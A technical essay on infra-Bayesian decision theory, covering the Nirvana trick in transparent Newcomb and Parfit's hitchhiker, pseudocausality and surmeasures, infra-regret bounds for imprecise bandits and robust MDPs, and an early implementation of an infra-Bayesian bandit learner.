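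That theorem allows hypotheses that no set of ordinary environments with Nirvana can represent. The termite letter and mugger problems do not need such hypotheses, because if the letter-writer or Omega mispredicts the agent, the agent always has some chance to prove the prediction wrong. The Nirvana trick can fail when a wrong prediction keeps the agent out of the only situation where it could prove the prediction wrong.

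## Transparent boxes and the limits of the trick

Making both boxes in Newcomb's problem transparent can leave the agent with no chance to contradict a wrong prediction. The agent now sees what the boxes hold before it chooses. The small box holds $1,000. Omega puts $1 million in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw that box full.

The agent has four policies, because it can respond differently to a full box and an empty one. If Omega predicts correctly, "always one-box" and "one-box only if full" both earn $1 million, "always two-box" earns $1,000, and "one-box only if empty" earns nothing. The hypothesis with Nirvana contains one environment for each policy that Omega might have predicted:

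| Agent's policy | Predicted: always one-box | Predicted: one-box only if empty | Predicted: one-box only if full | Predicted: always two-box | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $0 |
| One-box only if empty | Nirvana | $0 | Nirvana | Nirvana | $0 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always two-box | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

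The $1,000 in the third row is the problem. Omega has predicted that the agent always two-boxes, so the large box is empty. The agent takes both boxes, as Omega expected. Omega is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one and so never reaches Nirvana. Even an infinite reward for Nirvana would not change this entry.

The best guarantee is therefore $1,000, and the agent expects an empty box whatever it plans. Two policies share that guarantee. An agent that picks "one-box only if full" will get $1 million, more than it expected, while one that picks "always two-box" will get the expected $1,000. Maximin gives no reason to prefer the better policy, and a natural tie-breaker selects the worse one. If the agent favours a policy that does at least as well in every environment and better in some, it will always two-box, because that row has Nirvana where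 the other has $1 million.

Causal and evidential decision theorists do no better. They would take both boxes if they saw a full one, since that is worth $1,000 more, so an accurate Omega leaves the box empty for them. A functional decision theorist would take only the full box and so earns the $1 million. The infra-Bayesian agent is meant to approximate functional decision theory, but here it does worse.

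### When the prediction concerns an empty box

The trick works if Omega instead leaves the large box empty exactly when it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty.

| Agent's policy | Predicted: always one-box | Predicted: one-box only if empty | Predicted: one-box only if full | Predicted: always two-box | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
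| One-box only if empty | Nirvana | $1,001,000 | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,001,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always two-box | Nirvana | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Every policy's lowest value is now what it would earn against an accurate Omega. The agent plans to one-box if the large box is empty and two-box if it is full, and it earns $1,001,000. If Omega wrongly expected the agent to two-box on seeing the large box empty, Omega would leave that box empty, and the agent would then one-box and prove Omega wrong.

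In both versions, the best policy gives up $1,000 in one situation. In the empty-box version, the agent gives up the money so that it never faces an empty box, and in the full-box version, it does so in order to be able to face a full one. Kosoy and Appel found that perfect predictors cause trouble only in problems of the second kind, because a false prediction there keeps the agent from reaching the situation in which it could refute the prediction.

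### Pseudocausality

Infra-Bayesians call the property that separates the two versions pseudocausality. To define it, let S(π) be the set of histories that have positive probability when the agent follows policy π and Omega predicts this correctly. Let C(π) be the set of histories in which every action is the one π would take, whatever the observations are. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

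if S(π) ⊆ C(π*), then π is also optimal

When S(π) lies inside C(π*), the two policies differ only in situations that have probability zero under π. If Omega wrongly predicts π, an agent that follows π* behaves as π would in every situation that occurs, so it never contradicts the prediction and earns what π earns. If π is a poor policy, this lowers the worst case for π*. Pseudocausality rules that out for at least one optimal policy.

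The full-box version has two optimal policies, and both fail the test:

- **Always one-box.** Under "one-box only if empty", the only possible history is that the agent finds an empty box, takes it and gets nothing. "Always one-box" would act the same way in that history, but "one-box only if empty" is not optimal.
- **One-box only if full.** Under "always two-box", the only possible history is that the agent finds an empty box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. "One-box only if full" would act the same way there, but "always two-box" is not optimal.

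The empty-box version passes. Its optimal policy is to one-box only if the box is empty, and each of the other three policies leads to a history in which the optimal policy would have acted differently. The original Newcomb's problem, the termite letter and counterfactual mugging also pass.

A theorem connects this property to what the agent earns when it plays repeatedly. Suppose that game k, counting from 0, has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ in the agent's total reward, where the discount factor γ is below 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. In the version of the theory that replaces Nirvana with missing probability, the theorem says that if a problem is pseudocausal, then as γ approaches 1

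- the best value that the agent can guarantee under its model approaches the best value available against an accurate Omega, and
- any family of policies, one for each γ, that becomes optimal under the model also becomes optimal in the actual problem.

Pseudocausality is a sufficient condition, so the theorem does not imply that the agent must fail without it. The theorem also guarantees nothing about a single game, as the case of a slightly unreliable Omega shows.

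### A predictor that sometimes errs

The full-box version becomes pseudocausal if Omega still fills the box with probability ε when it predicts two-boxing on a full box. This is because a two-boxer then sometimes finds a full box and takes both boxes, which a one-boxer would never do.

Let ε be 0.01, and let a contradiction count as $1,001,000, the highest payoff in the game. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to always two-box, an agent that one-boxes only if the large box is full gets $1,000 with probability 0.99 and contradicts Omega with probability 0.01, which is worth $990 + $10,010 = $11,000. "Always two-box" is also worth $11,000, because 1% of the time the large box is full and the agent takes both. In a single game, the agent is still indifferent between the two policies, even though one-boxing on a full box would earn $1 million.

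Repetition breaks the tie. If Omega makes the same wrong prediction every time, the chance that the agent has not yet seen a full box after n games is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A contradiction removes the whole history, so it counts as the highest payoff in all n games. The average value per game is therefore

$1,001,000 − (1 − ε)ⁿ × $1,000,000

and the bad branch shrinks towards nothing as n grows. The worst case is not always a wrong prediction in every game, since an adversary can also mispredict in some games and predict correctly in the rest. The figures below allow for this.

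| Number of games | One-box only if full: guaranteed average | Always two-box: guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 10 | $96,600 | $11,000 |
| 100 | $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | $964,000 | $11,000 |
| 10,000 | $997,000 | $11,000 |

With 1,000 games, the worst case has about 99 wrong predictions. More would make it too likely that the agent catches one.

Oddly, the agent does better against a worse predictor. If Omega erred only once in a million times, the agent would need about ten million games to reach the guarantee it reaches here after 1,000.

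### Infinite rewards and infinitesimal chances

If Nirvana has infinite reward, the game doesn't need to be repeated when Omega is unreliable. If a wrong prediction gives the agent any positive chance of Nirvana, the environment with that prediction has infinite value, so it cannot be the worst case. "One-box only if full" is then worth $1 million in a single game, whether ε is 0.01 or one in a billion. But at ε = 0 its value drops to $1,000.

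Kosoy and Appel's 2020 version of the theory fixes this with surmeasures. A surmeasure is a measure that also labels each history ending in Nirvana as possible or impossible. A history with positive mass must be labelled possible, but a history with zero mass may be too. Its weight is then an infinitesimal, written 0⁺. In the full-box problem, the environment in which Omega predicts "always two-box" gives the full box a weight of 0⁺. An agent that would one-box on seeing the full box therefore has an infinitesimal chance of an infinite reward. By stipulation, this counts as an infinite reward, so the worst case for "one-box only if full" is again $1 million.

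This is less arbitrary than it sounds. As Omega's chance of error falls to 0.01, then 0.001, and so on, the usual measure of distance has the environments approaching one where Nirvana cannot happen, and the infinite value vanishes at the limit. Kosoy and Appel changed the distance so that an environment where Nirvana is possible cannot come arbitrarily close to one where it is not. They proved that adding the missing limits of such series produces exactly the surmeasures.

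Another repair makes the agent explore. With probability ε, a coin makes the agent do the opposite of what it intends. Omega can see the coin and tries to predict the intention. Suppose Omega wrongly thinks that the agent intends to two-box on a full box. When the coin triggers exploration, Omega expects the agent to end up one-boxing, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that, which contradicts the prediction, although the coin makes it take both. Exploration lowers the agent's expected payoff even when Omega is right, because Omega leaves the box empty for a one-boxer whenever the coin triggers exploration. With ε at 0.01, the expected payoff falls from $1 million to $990,000.

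### Why Nirvana is usually finite

Even in 2020, Kosoy and Appel thought it more elegant to treat Nirvana as the maximum reward of 1 at every later step, rather than as an infinite reward. If Nirvana is infinite and occurs in a branch that did not happen, the constant in the infra-Bayesian update is infinite too. When hypotheses are mixed, one with a weight of one in a billion outweighs all the others if it includes some chance of an infinite reward. The 2020 version avoids these problems by removing Nirvana before mixing hypotheses and restoring it afterwards, and by discarding some possibilities before each update. A finite Nirvana needs fewer special rules and fits the ordinary theory of learning from discounted rewards.

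Its weakness, already seen with the mugger's biased coin, is that a small chance of Nirvana may not make up for a misprediction that does the agent great harm. In Appel's example, an agent has died and is being judged by the Egyptian god Anubis, who admits it to the afterlife or has it devoured depending on how he thinks it would act in some very unlikely situation. If he is wrong, the agent loses almost everything, and its slim chance of proving him wrong makes up for very little of that loss.

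Appel worked out how much Nirvana must be worth. Compare what happens under a false prediction with what would have happened under a correct one, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that for every false prediction

chance of contradicting the prediction ≥ x × distance

for some x between 0 and 1. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and x while Nirvana is worth 1, allowing false predictions does not change any policy's worst case. In other words, Nirvana should be worth 1/x times the highest ordinary reward.

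When Omega errs with probability 0.01, a false prediction can turn a box that is certain to be full into one that is empty 99% of the time, and the agent has only a 1% chance of exposing the false prediction. The condition holds with x = 0.01, so a Nirvana of $100.1 million is enough for the agent to value "one-box only if full" correctly in a single game. If Omega never errs, the chance of exposure is zero, so no positive x satisfies the condition.

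Delay has a similar effect to rarity. If the agent contradicts a prediction after t steps, a reward of 1 from then on has a discounted value of γᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 500 steps, this is less than 0.01. Raising γ helps if the delay is fixed, but not if the delay also grows as γ rises. Appel left such cases for later work.

Distant predictions can still cause problems with infinite Nirvana. The 2020 theory requires that changes to a policy in the far future have little influence on the present, partly to ensure that a best policy exists. It allows an Omega that fills the box if the agent will one-box in the next 100 games, but not one that fills the box only if the agent will one-box forever, because two-boxing just once, even in the millionth game, would change what is in the box today.

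### Four kinds of hypothesis

The 2020 theory sorts hypotheses by how the agent's policy can affect what happens.

| Kind | What the hypothesis contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A set of ordinary environments, which may include Nirvana | Newcomb's problem with Nirvana |
| Pseudocausal | The possible results of each policy, without Nirvana, subject to a consistency condition | Newcomb's problem with Nirvana removed |
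| Acausal | The possible results of each policy, without Nirvana or that condition | Full-box problem with a perfect Omega |
| Surcausal | A set of environments in which Nirvana may have an infinitesimal chance | The same problem with surmeasures |

The consistency condition is similar to the definition given earlier, but it is stricter and applies to all policies, not just the optimal ones. Suppose a distribution over histories is a possible result of policy π, and another policy π′ would take the same actions as π in every history that has positive probability under that distribution. The distribution must then also be a possible result of π′. In the full-box problem, "always two-box" leads to an empty box and $1,000. The condition would make this a possible result of "one-box only if full" too, reducing that policy's worst case from $1 million to $1,000.

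With an acausal hypothesis, the modeller can leave out the impossible bad result by hand and record that "one-box only if full" leads to $1 million. A maximin agent that starts with this hypothesis chooses correctly. Kosoy and Appel proved that adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and that removing Nirvana turns it back. Acausal and surcausal hypotheses correspond in the same way. A modeller can therefore do without Nirvana, but must then stop describing the agent's beliefs as a set of environments.

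Appel rebuilt this scheme in 2021, calling the earlier account "somewhat embarrassing" because of its many technical conditions. The new version distinguishes causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses by what the hidden state of the world must contain. For a causal hypothesis, the state is an environment that responds to whatever the agent does. For a pseudocausal one, it is a destiny, a complete history that includes the agent's actions, and the agent receives the best outcome if it defies that destiny. For an acausal one, the state also contains the agent's policy.

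According to the revision, much of the earlier trouble arose because the 2020 version combined an infinite Nirvana with utilities between 0 and 1. In the new version, a contradiction is worth 1 if utilities are limited to that range and infinity otherwise. With the finite value, pseudocausality becomes stricter, requiring that a false prediction never leave the agent worse off than a correct one.

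Appel also proved that every well-behaved model in which the agent affects hidden states only through its actions produces a pseudocausal hypothesis, apart from a possible change of scale. No such model can give the right values for the full-box problem with a perfect Omega. A model that represents that problem must have a starting state that depends on the agent's policy.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

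A thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure as the full-box problem. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Once in town, she gains nothing by paying. Suppose being rescued is worth $1 million to her.

If she plans to pay and the driver expects this, she ends up with $999,000. If he wrongly expects her to refuse, he leaves her in the desert with $0, and she has no chance to show him he was wrong. Her worst case if she plans to refuse is also $0, so she is indifferent between the two policies, even though only planning to pay would save her life. An acausal hypothesis represents the problem correctly, but a set of ordinary environments with Nirvana cannot.

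Now suppose the driver takes 1% of the people he expects to refuse. With an infinite Nirvana, paying has a worst case of $999,000 and refusing has a worst case of $10,000, so she plans to pay. If Nirvana is worth only $1 million, both policies have a worst case of $10,000 in a single game. Repeated play separated the policies in the transparent-box problem, but it doesn't help much here because she may die in the first game.

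### How serious is the failure?

Some readers see the transparent case as a sign of a broader problem. One cited it to support the complaint that the trick only returns what the modeller put in, because an agent that sees proof that it one-boxes will one-box, and likewise for two-boxing. Another suggested that infra-Bayesians study the statistics of environments rather than their internal workings, and pointed to transparent Newcomb as a symptom of this.

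Kosoy rejected that description, arguing that the hypotheses reflect the structure of each problem, so the amount of experience an agent needs should depend on how complicated that structure is. An agent that treated its environment as a black box and learned only by trial and error would need far more experience.

Kosoy defends the failure itself by arguing that it may be unavoidable for an agent that learns. A learner that observes something impossible under a hypothesis has to discard that hypothesis and act on the ones that remain. Suppose the agent would two-box on seeing a full box. The hypothesis that Omega is a perfect predictor then implies that the agent will never see one. If a full box does appear, the agent must discard the hypothesis, which was its only reason to leave the $1,000 behind. When a reader replied that a good learning agent should solve the problem anyway, Kosoy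 suspected that someone could prove this impossible.

Kosoy later qualified this, saying that pseudocausality is not quite the right condition in infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory whose hypotheses describe both the physical world and the computations that run in it. A physicalist agent of this kind would one-box in a simple repeated version of the full-box problem, but Kosoy expected more complicated cases to remain difficult.

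I think the perfect predictor matters less than these exchanges suggest, because any real predictor makes mistakes. A very good predictor with a finite Nirvana is the more practical difficulty. This problem passes the test for pseudocausality, and the theorem guarantees the right behaviour in the limit. But if Omega errs only once in a million times, the agent may run out of games long before that guarantee becomes useful.

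## Repeated choice and what a learning agent can guarantee

When Omega was slightly unreliable, repeating the game distinguished the better policy from the worse one only after enough rounds. Learning theorists study how many rounds an agent needs and how much it is guaranteed to earn in the meantime. Their simplest problem is the bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, called arms after the lever of a slot machine. In each round the agent picks one arm and sees only that arm's result.

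In the classic version, each arm has a fixed reward distribution. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis instead gives each arm a credal set. The reward distribution can be a different member of this set in every round, and it can depend on everything the agent has done so far.

### Two kinds of regret

Suppose an angler chooses each morning between a harbour and a reef. Her reward is the fraction of her net that she fills. Under her hypothesis, the harbour's expected reward is at least 0.6 each day, whatever has happened before, and the reef's reward is unconstrained.

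Ordinary regret compares her with someone who knows the true environment e:

max over π′ of U(π′, e) − U(π, e)

Infra-regret compares her with someone who knows only the true hypothesis H, which is a set of environments:

max over π′ of ( min over e in H of U(π′, e) ) − min over e in H of U(π, e)

If H contains a single environment, the two are the same. Suppose the harbour in fact yields 0.6 a day and the reef 0.9, and she fishes for 1,000 days.

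| Policy | Actual total | Ordinary regret | Guaranteed total | Infra-regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always harbour | 600 | 300 | 600 | 0 |
| Always reef | 900 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

She catches 300 fewer netfuls by staying in the harbour than she would have caught at the reef. But under her hypothesis the reef could have been empty, so the extra netfuls were not guaranteed and her infra-regret is zero.

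### Learning which hypothesis is true

The angler has nothing to learn if she already knows that the harbour is good. Suppose instead that she has two hypotheses, one that the harbour yields at least 0.6 a day and the other that the reef does. Neither hypothesis constrains the yield at the other place. She wants to average close to 0.6 whichever hypothesis is true.

She could try each place for fifty days and settle at the better one, but this can fail badly. If only the harbour hypothesis is true, the reef may yield 0.9 for fifty days and nothing afterwards, so she has to keep checking.

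A rule that works is to start at the reef and leave for good once her total there falls more than a fixed margin below 0.6 a day. Over 10,000 days, a margin of 200 is enough. If the reef hypothesis is true, the chance that she leaves by mistake is below 0.04%, by a standard bound on runs of bad luck (Hoeffding's inequality), and she loses about 2 netfuls on average from this risk. If the harbour hypothesis is true, she falls at most about 201 netfuls short before she leaves the reef, and she gets 0.6 a day after that. Her guaranteed average is therefore about 0.58. Over a million days, she can use a margin of 2,000 with the same chance of error, and her guaranteed average rises to about 0.598. The shortfall grows with the square root of the time, so it is only ten times as large over a hundred times as many days.

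A class of hypotheses is learnable if one algorithm can make the average infra-regret per round shrink to zero under every hypothesis in the class. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses a slightly stronger definition, in which the total infra-regret over T rounds must grow no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1. In the long run, the agent then earns on average at least what any true hypothesis guarantees. When several hypotheses are true at once, the highest guarantee applies. If the class also contained a true hypothesis that the reef yields at least 0.8, a good learner would average close to 0.8.

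Infra-Bayesians have also proved that the same rule works for every learnable class whose hypotheses can be listed one by one. If an agent gives each hypothesis a positive weight and picks the policy with the highest weighted average of guaranteed values, it learns the class as it becomes more patient.

### The bounds of 2024 and 2025

With only two arms, the angler does not need most of this theory. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for adversarial bandits, in which the payoffs can change in any way. One of them, Exp3, picks arms at random but favours those that have yielded more, and it yields nearly as much as the best single arm would have over the same days. If the harbour hypothesis is true, the harbour would have yielded at least 0.6 a day, so Exp3 also gets close to 0.6. But its shortfall grows with the square root of the number of arms, and an agent that has to set twenty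 switches has more than a million arms, one for each combination of settings.

Kosoy first gave bounds for a large class of problems with many arms in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The method represents "irreducible uncertainty as a zero-sum game", in the words of the journal version's subtitle (Kosoy, 2025). The agent picks an arm, an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's credal set, and the agent measures its regret against the value of this game.

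The main assumption is that each hypothesis consists of linear equations. For example, a hypothesis might fix how many sacks of grain a field yields on average at each level of watering, but not how many are wheat and how many are barley. If the total is ten sacks, and wheat sells for 3 and barley for 1, the guaranteed income is 10. The agent sees the whole harvest, not just the income, which helps it learn the equations.

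The unknown part of a hypothesis is a list of Z numbers, and the hypothesis imposes W equations. With T rounds, the infra-regret is at most of order

Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(W × T)

apart from logarithmic factors. R measures how sensitive the equations are to small errors. The quantity s depends on the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the space of distributions. If they only graze the edge, a tiny error in the hypothesis can change the worst case a great deal, and the bound becomes large. Neither the number of arms nor the number of outcomes appears in it. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* also has a bound that grows only with the logarithm of T if a fixed gap separates the best choices from the rest, and it warns that hypotheses made up only of inequalities about the reward, like the angler's, often have poor bounds.

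Appel and Kosoy reduced the Z² to Z, which matches the classical theory of linear bandits. Their method covers much more than bandits, because one "arm" can be a policy for an episode of many steps. It uses the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and others introduced for ordinary learning problems. The coefficient captures the idea that an agent should either earn the reward a hypothesis predicts or find evidence against it.

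Let V(M) be the best value that hypothesis M guarantees. Suppose the agent has a forecast of what each action a will produce, and let f(a) be the reward it forecasts. Let d(a, M) be the distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution that M allows for a. One version of the coefficient is

min over p of max over M of ( V(M) − average of [ f(a) + γ × d(a, M)² ] )

where p gives the probability of choosing each action, the average is over actions drawn from p, and γ sets how much the agent values information.

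Suppose the angler's forecast is 0.4 for both places. Either of her hypotheses guarantees 0.6, so she expects to fall short by 0.2. But the harbour hypothesis does not allow an average of 0.4 at the harbour, so each visit there tests it, and visits to the reef test the other hypothesis in the same way. If she divides her time between the two places, the second term offsets part of the shortfall. Only a forecast below 0.6 is at a positive distance from "at least 0.6". A forecast of 0.9 for the harbour is at distance zero, because the hypothesis allows it.

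Appel and Kosoy's main theorem uses a version that chooses the best γ for a given margin of error ε. If D(ε) is the largest value of this coefficient over all possible forecasts, then

infra-regret ≤ 2T × D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total squared distance between the forecasts and a true hypothesis, α limits how much the forecasts overstate the reward in total, and each limit may fail with probability δ.

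An accurate ordinary forecaster is also not too optimistic, but with credal sets, a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis says that an arm yields at least 0.7. If the arm always yields 0.8 and the agent keeps forecasting 0.9, the forecast never conflicts with the hypothesis, yet it is always too high.

Appel and Kosoy get their forecasts from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who, if that hypothesis is true, profits whenever the forecasts stray from what it allows. One extra bettor profits whenever the forecasts are too optimistic. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep profiting forever, so both kinds of error must stay small. For a finite class with n hypotheses, β is ln(2n/δ), which is only about 12 for a thousand hypotheses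 and a δ of 0.01.

If D(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, the infra-regret grows roughly as √T. If D(ε) shrinks as √ε, the upper bound on infra-regret grows as T to the power 3/4, while the lower bound grows only as √T. Despite this wide gap, the theory determines which problems are learnable in Appel and Kosoy's sense, apart from the difficulty of forecasting. The class is learnable if D(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and no algorithm can learn it if D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every such power.

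### Robust Markov decision processes

In the robust Markov decision processes described earlier, the agent knows the limits on the unknown probabilities in advance. Appel and Kosoy's agent has to learn those limits while it acts. They give the example of a housework robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but not the behaviour of the people around it, which may also depend on what the robot did earlier.

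The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Its infra-regret is at most of order √(H² × S³ × A × T), apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that under at least one behaviour open to the environment, the agent's expected total reward over the rest of an episode can never exceed 1. The best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. Halving the bound on average infra-regret per episode takes about eight times as many episodes with the earlier result and four times as many with the new one.

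Appel and Kosoy do not show that their algorithm can run in a reasonable time. No one yet knows whether any fast algorithm achieves a bound proportional to √T for these problems. An existing method does so for two-player games, but it requires the learner to see the opponent's moves, and a robot cannot see which distribution its environment has chosen.

### What a computer can do quickly

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* does not address computing time either. The web post *linear infra bayesian bandits* describes the work as a test on a toy model, which showed that learning does not need an unreasonable amount of data. According to the post, there was no fast algorithm probably because nobody had got around to finding one.

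Kosoy and Pathak have since found one for a special case, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). The arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains the combinations of arm and outcome it has good evidence for. It picks an arm that looks best when it minimises over outcomes, with a penalty on those far outside the ellipsoid. It plays this arm until the average result contradicts the ellipsoid strongly enough, then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again.

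In a simpler version the learner plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds, and its infra-regret grows as T to the power 2/3. Stopping early when the evidence is strong brings this down to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do much better. (Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes.)

Small changes make the problem much harder. If the outcomes fill a simplex, the shape formed by all distributions over a finite list, the problem is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless a central conjecture in computer science is false. The problem is also NP-hard if the arms fill a general shape with flat faces. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is hard. Fast algorithms are therefore scarce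 partly because the problem itself is hard, and partly because nobody has looked for them.

### Does fear of disaster stop the agent from learning?

A worst-case agent might never try anything new. Suppose the angler has 1,000 days and knows that the harbour yields exactly 0.5 a day. One hypothesis is that the reef yields at least 0.8 a day, and another leaves the reef's yield unconstrained. She considers fishing the reef until her total there falls more than 60 below what 0.8 a day would have given her.

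| Policy | Guaranteed if the reef is good | Guaranteed if the reef is unknown | Lowest | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always harbour | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Try the reef | about 800 | 462 | 462 | about 631 |

In the worst case, the reef is empty for 76 days and she loses 38. If she puts both hypotheses into one credal set, only this loss counts and she never leaves the harbour. If she weights them instead, she goes to the reef as long as the good hypothesis has a weight above about 0.11. Infra-Bayesian learners use weights for this reason.

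With weights, disasters that make every action equally bad also drop out of the choice, but few disasters do that. In the earlier meteor example, working was better than calling home by 0.1 on an ordinary day and worse by 0.02 if the meteor struck, so the agent calls only if the meteor's weight is above about 0.83. If the call were better by 0.5 when the meteor struck, a weight of about 0.17 would be enough. A precaution can need even less weight. If going to a shelter is worse than working by 0.01 on an ordinary day and better by 0.5 when a meteor strikes, the agent goes once the weight passes about 0.02.

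A Bayesian who believed in a 2% chance of a meteor strike would also go to the shelter. The infra-Bayesian would go even if its hypothesis only allowed for a strike without predicting one, because the worst case within that hypothesis is a certain strike. A weight of 0.05 on "anything may happen" therefore has the same effect as a 5% chance of disaster.

Experience reduces the weight on "anything may happen", but by how much depends on what the agent did. The infra-Bayesian update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the amount still at stake under it, V₁ − V₀. Suppose "anything may happen" starts at 0.05, the rest of the weight is on a hypothesis that rules a meteor out, and no meteor falls that day. If the agent went to work, its guarantee under "anything may happen" was already zero, so nothing is at stake and the weight drops to zero. If it called its parents, the weight drops to about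 0.001. If it went to the shelter, the weight drops only to about 0.026, because sheltering made the agent's guarantee depend partly on what happens if there is no meteor.

The agent cannot rule out, before next year, a hypothesis that guarantees safety until then and nothing afterwards. The reply to the pessimism objection therefore works only if the agent gives most of its weight to hypotheses that limit the chance of disaster. Favouring simple hypotheses is one way to do this, but it brings back some of the arbitrariness of a single prior, which the angler may have adopted a credal set to avoid.

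### Why not minimise regret instead?

Minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, seems less pessimistic than maximin. In learning problems, it compares the agent with the best it could have done in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid minimax regret because that standard can be impossible to approach. They cite a family of robust Markov decision processes in which any learner's regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

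A combination lock shows how this can happen. Suppose a chest on the beach opens for only one sequence of twenty left and right turns, gives no sign of progress, and holds a full net of fish every day. The angler can try one sequence a day or fish in the harbour for 0.6. Somebody who knew the sequence would earn 1 a day, so her ordinary regret grows by at least 0.4 every day until she finds it among the 1,048,576 possibilities. Her infra-regret is zero if she stays in the harbour, provided that her true hypotheses give no guarantee about the chest. If she had a separate hypothesis for each sequence, keeping infra-regret low would be impossible for the same reason, but the theory lets her leave such hypotheses out.

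Hindsight comparisons are also hard to interpret when the environment reacts to the agent's choices. If other boats follow her to the reef, the good catches there on the days she stayed away do not show what she would have caught by going every day.

Minimax regret also works badly with Nirvana. In Newcomb's problem with a Nirvana of $2 million, the largest regret is $1 million for one-boxing and $1,999,000 for two-boxing, so the agent still takes one box. But with an infinite Nirvana, both regrets are infinite and the agent has no reason to prefer either choice. This happens because minimax regret counts missing Nirvana as a loss even though the agent will never reach it, whereas maximin lets the agent ignore it.

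### Are the guarantees worth having?

A critic can object that infra-regret makes learning easier by lowering the standard. An angler who spends her whole life fishing in the harbour, next to a reef full of fish, has no infra-regret if none of her hypotheses includes the reef. The guarantee is only as strong as the best true hypothesis in her class, so if the only true one allows any outcome, she is guaranteed nothing.

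The alternatives have serious problems too. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every member of the class may not belong to the class itself. So if Alice learns well, her strategy may fall outside the class Bob assumed, and a guarantee that requires the exact truth to be among his hypotheses would not apply. A partial description of Alice can be true even then. Bob could instead use an algorithm such as Exp3, which competes with the best policy from a fixed list and requires no assumptions about Alice, but its regret bound grows with the square root of the length of the list.

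The infra-Bayesian bounds seem most useful between these extremes, where the agent has too many options to try one by one and can find true, valuable regularities. The evidence is still theoretical, and the fast algorithm covers only a narrow case.

All these bounds also require that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose there are two doors. One hypothesis says that the left door is fatal and the right one leads to a reward of 1 a day forever, and the other says the reverse. Whichever door the agent opens, it loses everything under one of the hypotheses. If it tosses a coin, it loses on average half of the achievable reward under each, however many days follow. Bayesian learners have the same problem. A bandit offers the same arms in every round, and each episode starts afresh in Appel and Kosoy's robust decision processes, so the theorems don't cover irreversible choices like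 the one facing Parfit's hitchhiker.

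## A program that plays bandits and Newcomb's problem

Most theorems about infra-Bayesian learning come without a program that could run the agent they describe. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published a small working agent, which they present as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. Twelve of the thirteen authors share first authorship, and the other was their mentor in SPAR, an AI safety research programme open to people without research experience. Their agent handles only stateless problems, in which it faces the same choice in every round.

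### What the program stores

The program stores its belief as a list of a-measures, keeping only the corners of the set. Each a-measure contains a distribution over infinite histories, which no computer can write out in full. But in a bandit with independent rounds, the order of the results does not matter, so the program needs to count only each arm's pulls and rewards. It describes each arm by a short list of possible reward probabilities with weights.

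Suppose the list contains 0.3 and 0.7 with equal weights, and the arm has given a reward on two of three pulls. The observed sequence has probability 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.063 under the first value and 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147 under the second. Within a single a-measure, the update follows Bayes' rule, so the weights become 0.3 and 0.7, and the chance of a reward on the next pull is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58.

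To choose an action, the program searches a grid of policies. In a stateless problem a policy is a probability for each action, so with two actions the grid might run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The program picks the maximin policy on the grid, draws an action from it, and updates on the result. The search takes little computation with two actions, but ten actions and the same steps would give 92,378 policies.

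Aryal and colleagues first checked that the program reduces to a Bayesian agent when it has only one a-measure. They ran both agents on four two-armed bandits with fixed odds, using the same hypotheses, uniform prior and random seeds. The two agents' choices and regrets were identical. This is good evidence that the code is right, but it doesn't test the worst-case rule, because taking the minimum over one a-measure changes nothing.

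### Two arms with uncertain odds

In the second experiment, each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 can change every round. The agent knows only that this probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. It always pulls the second arm, because that arm has the higher minimum and guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The agent doesn't switch even if the first arm keeps giving more, since an adversary might be setting the probabilities to lure it.

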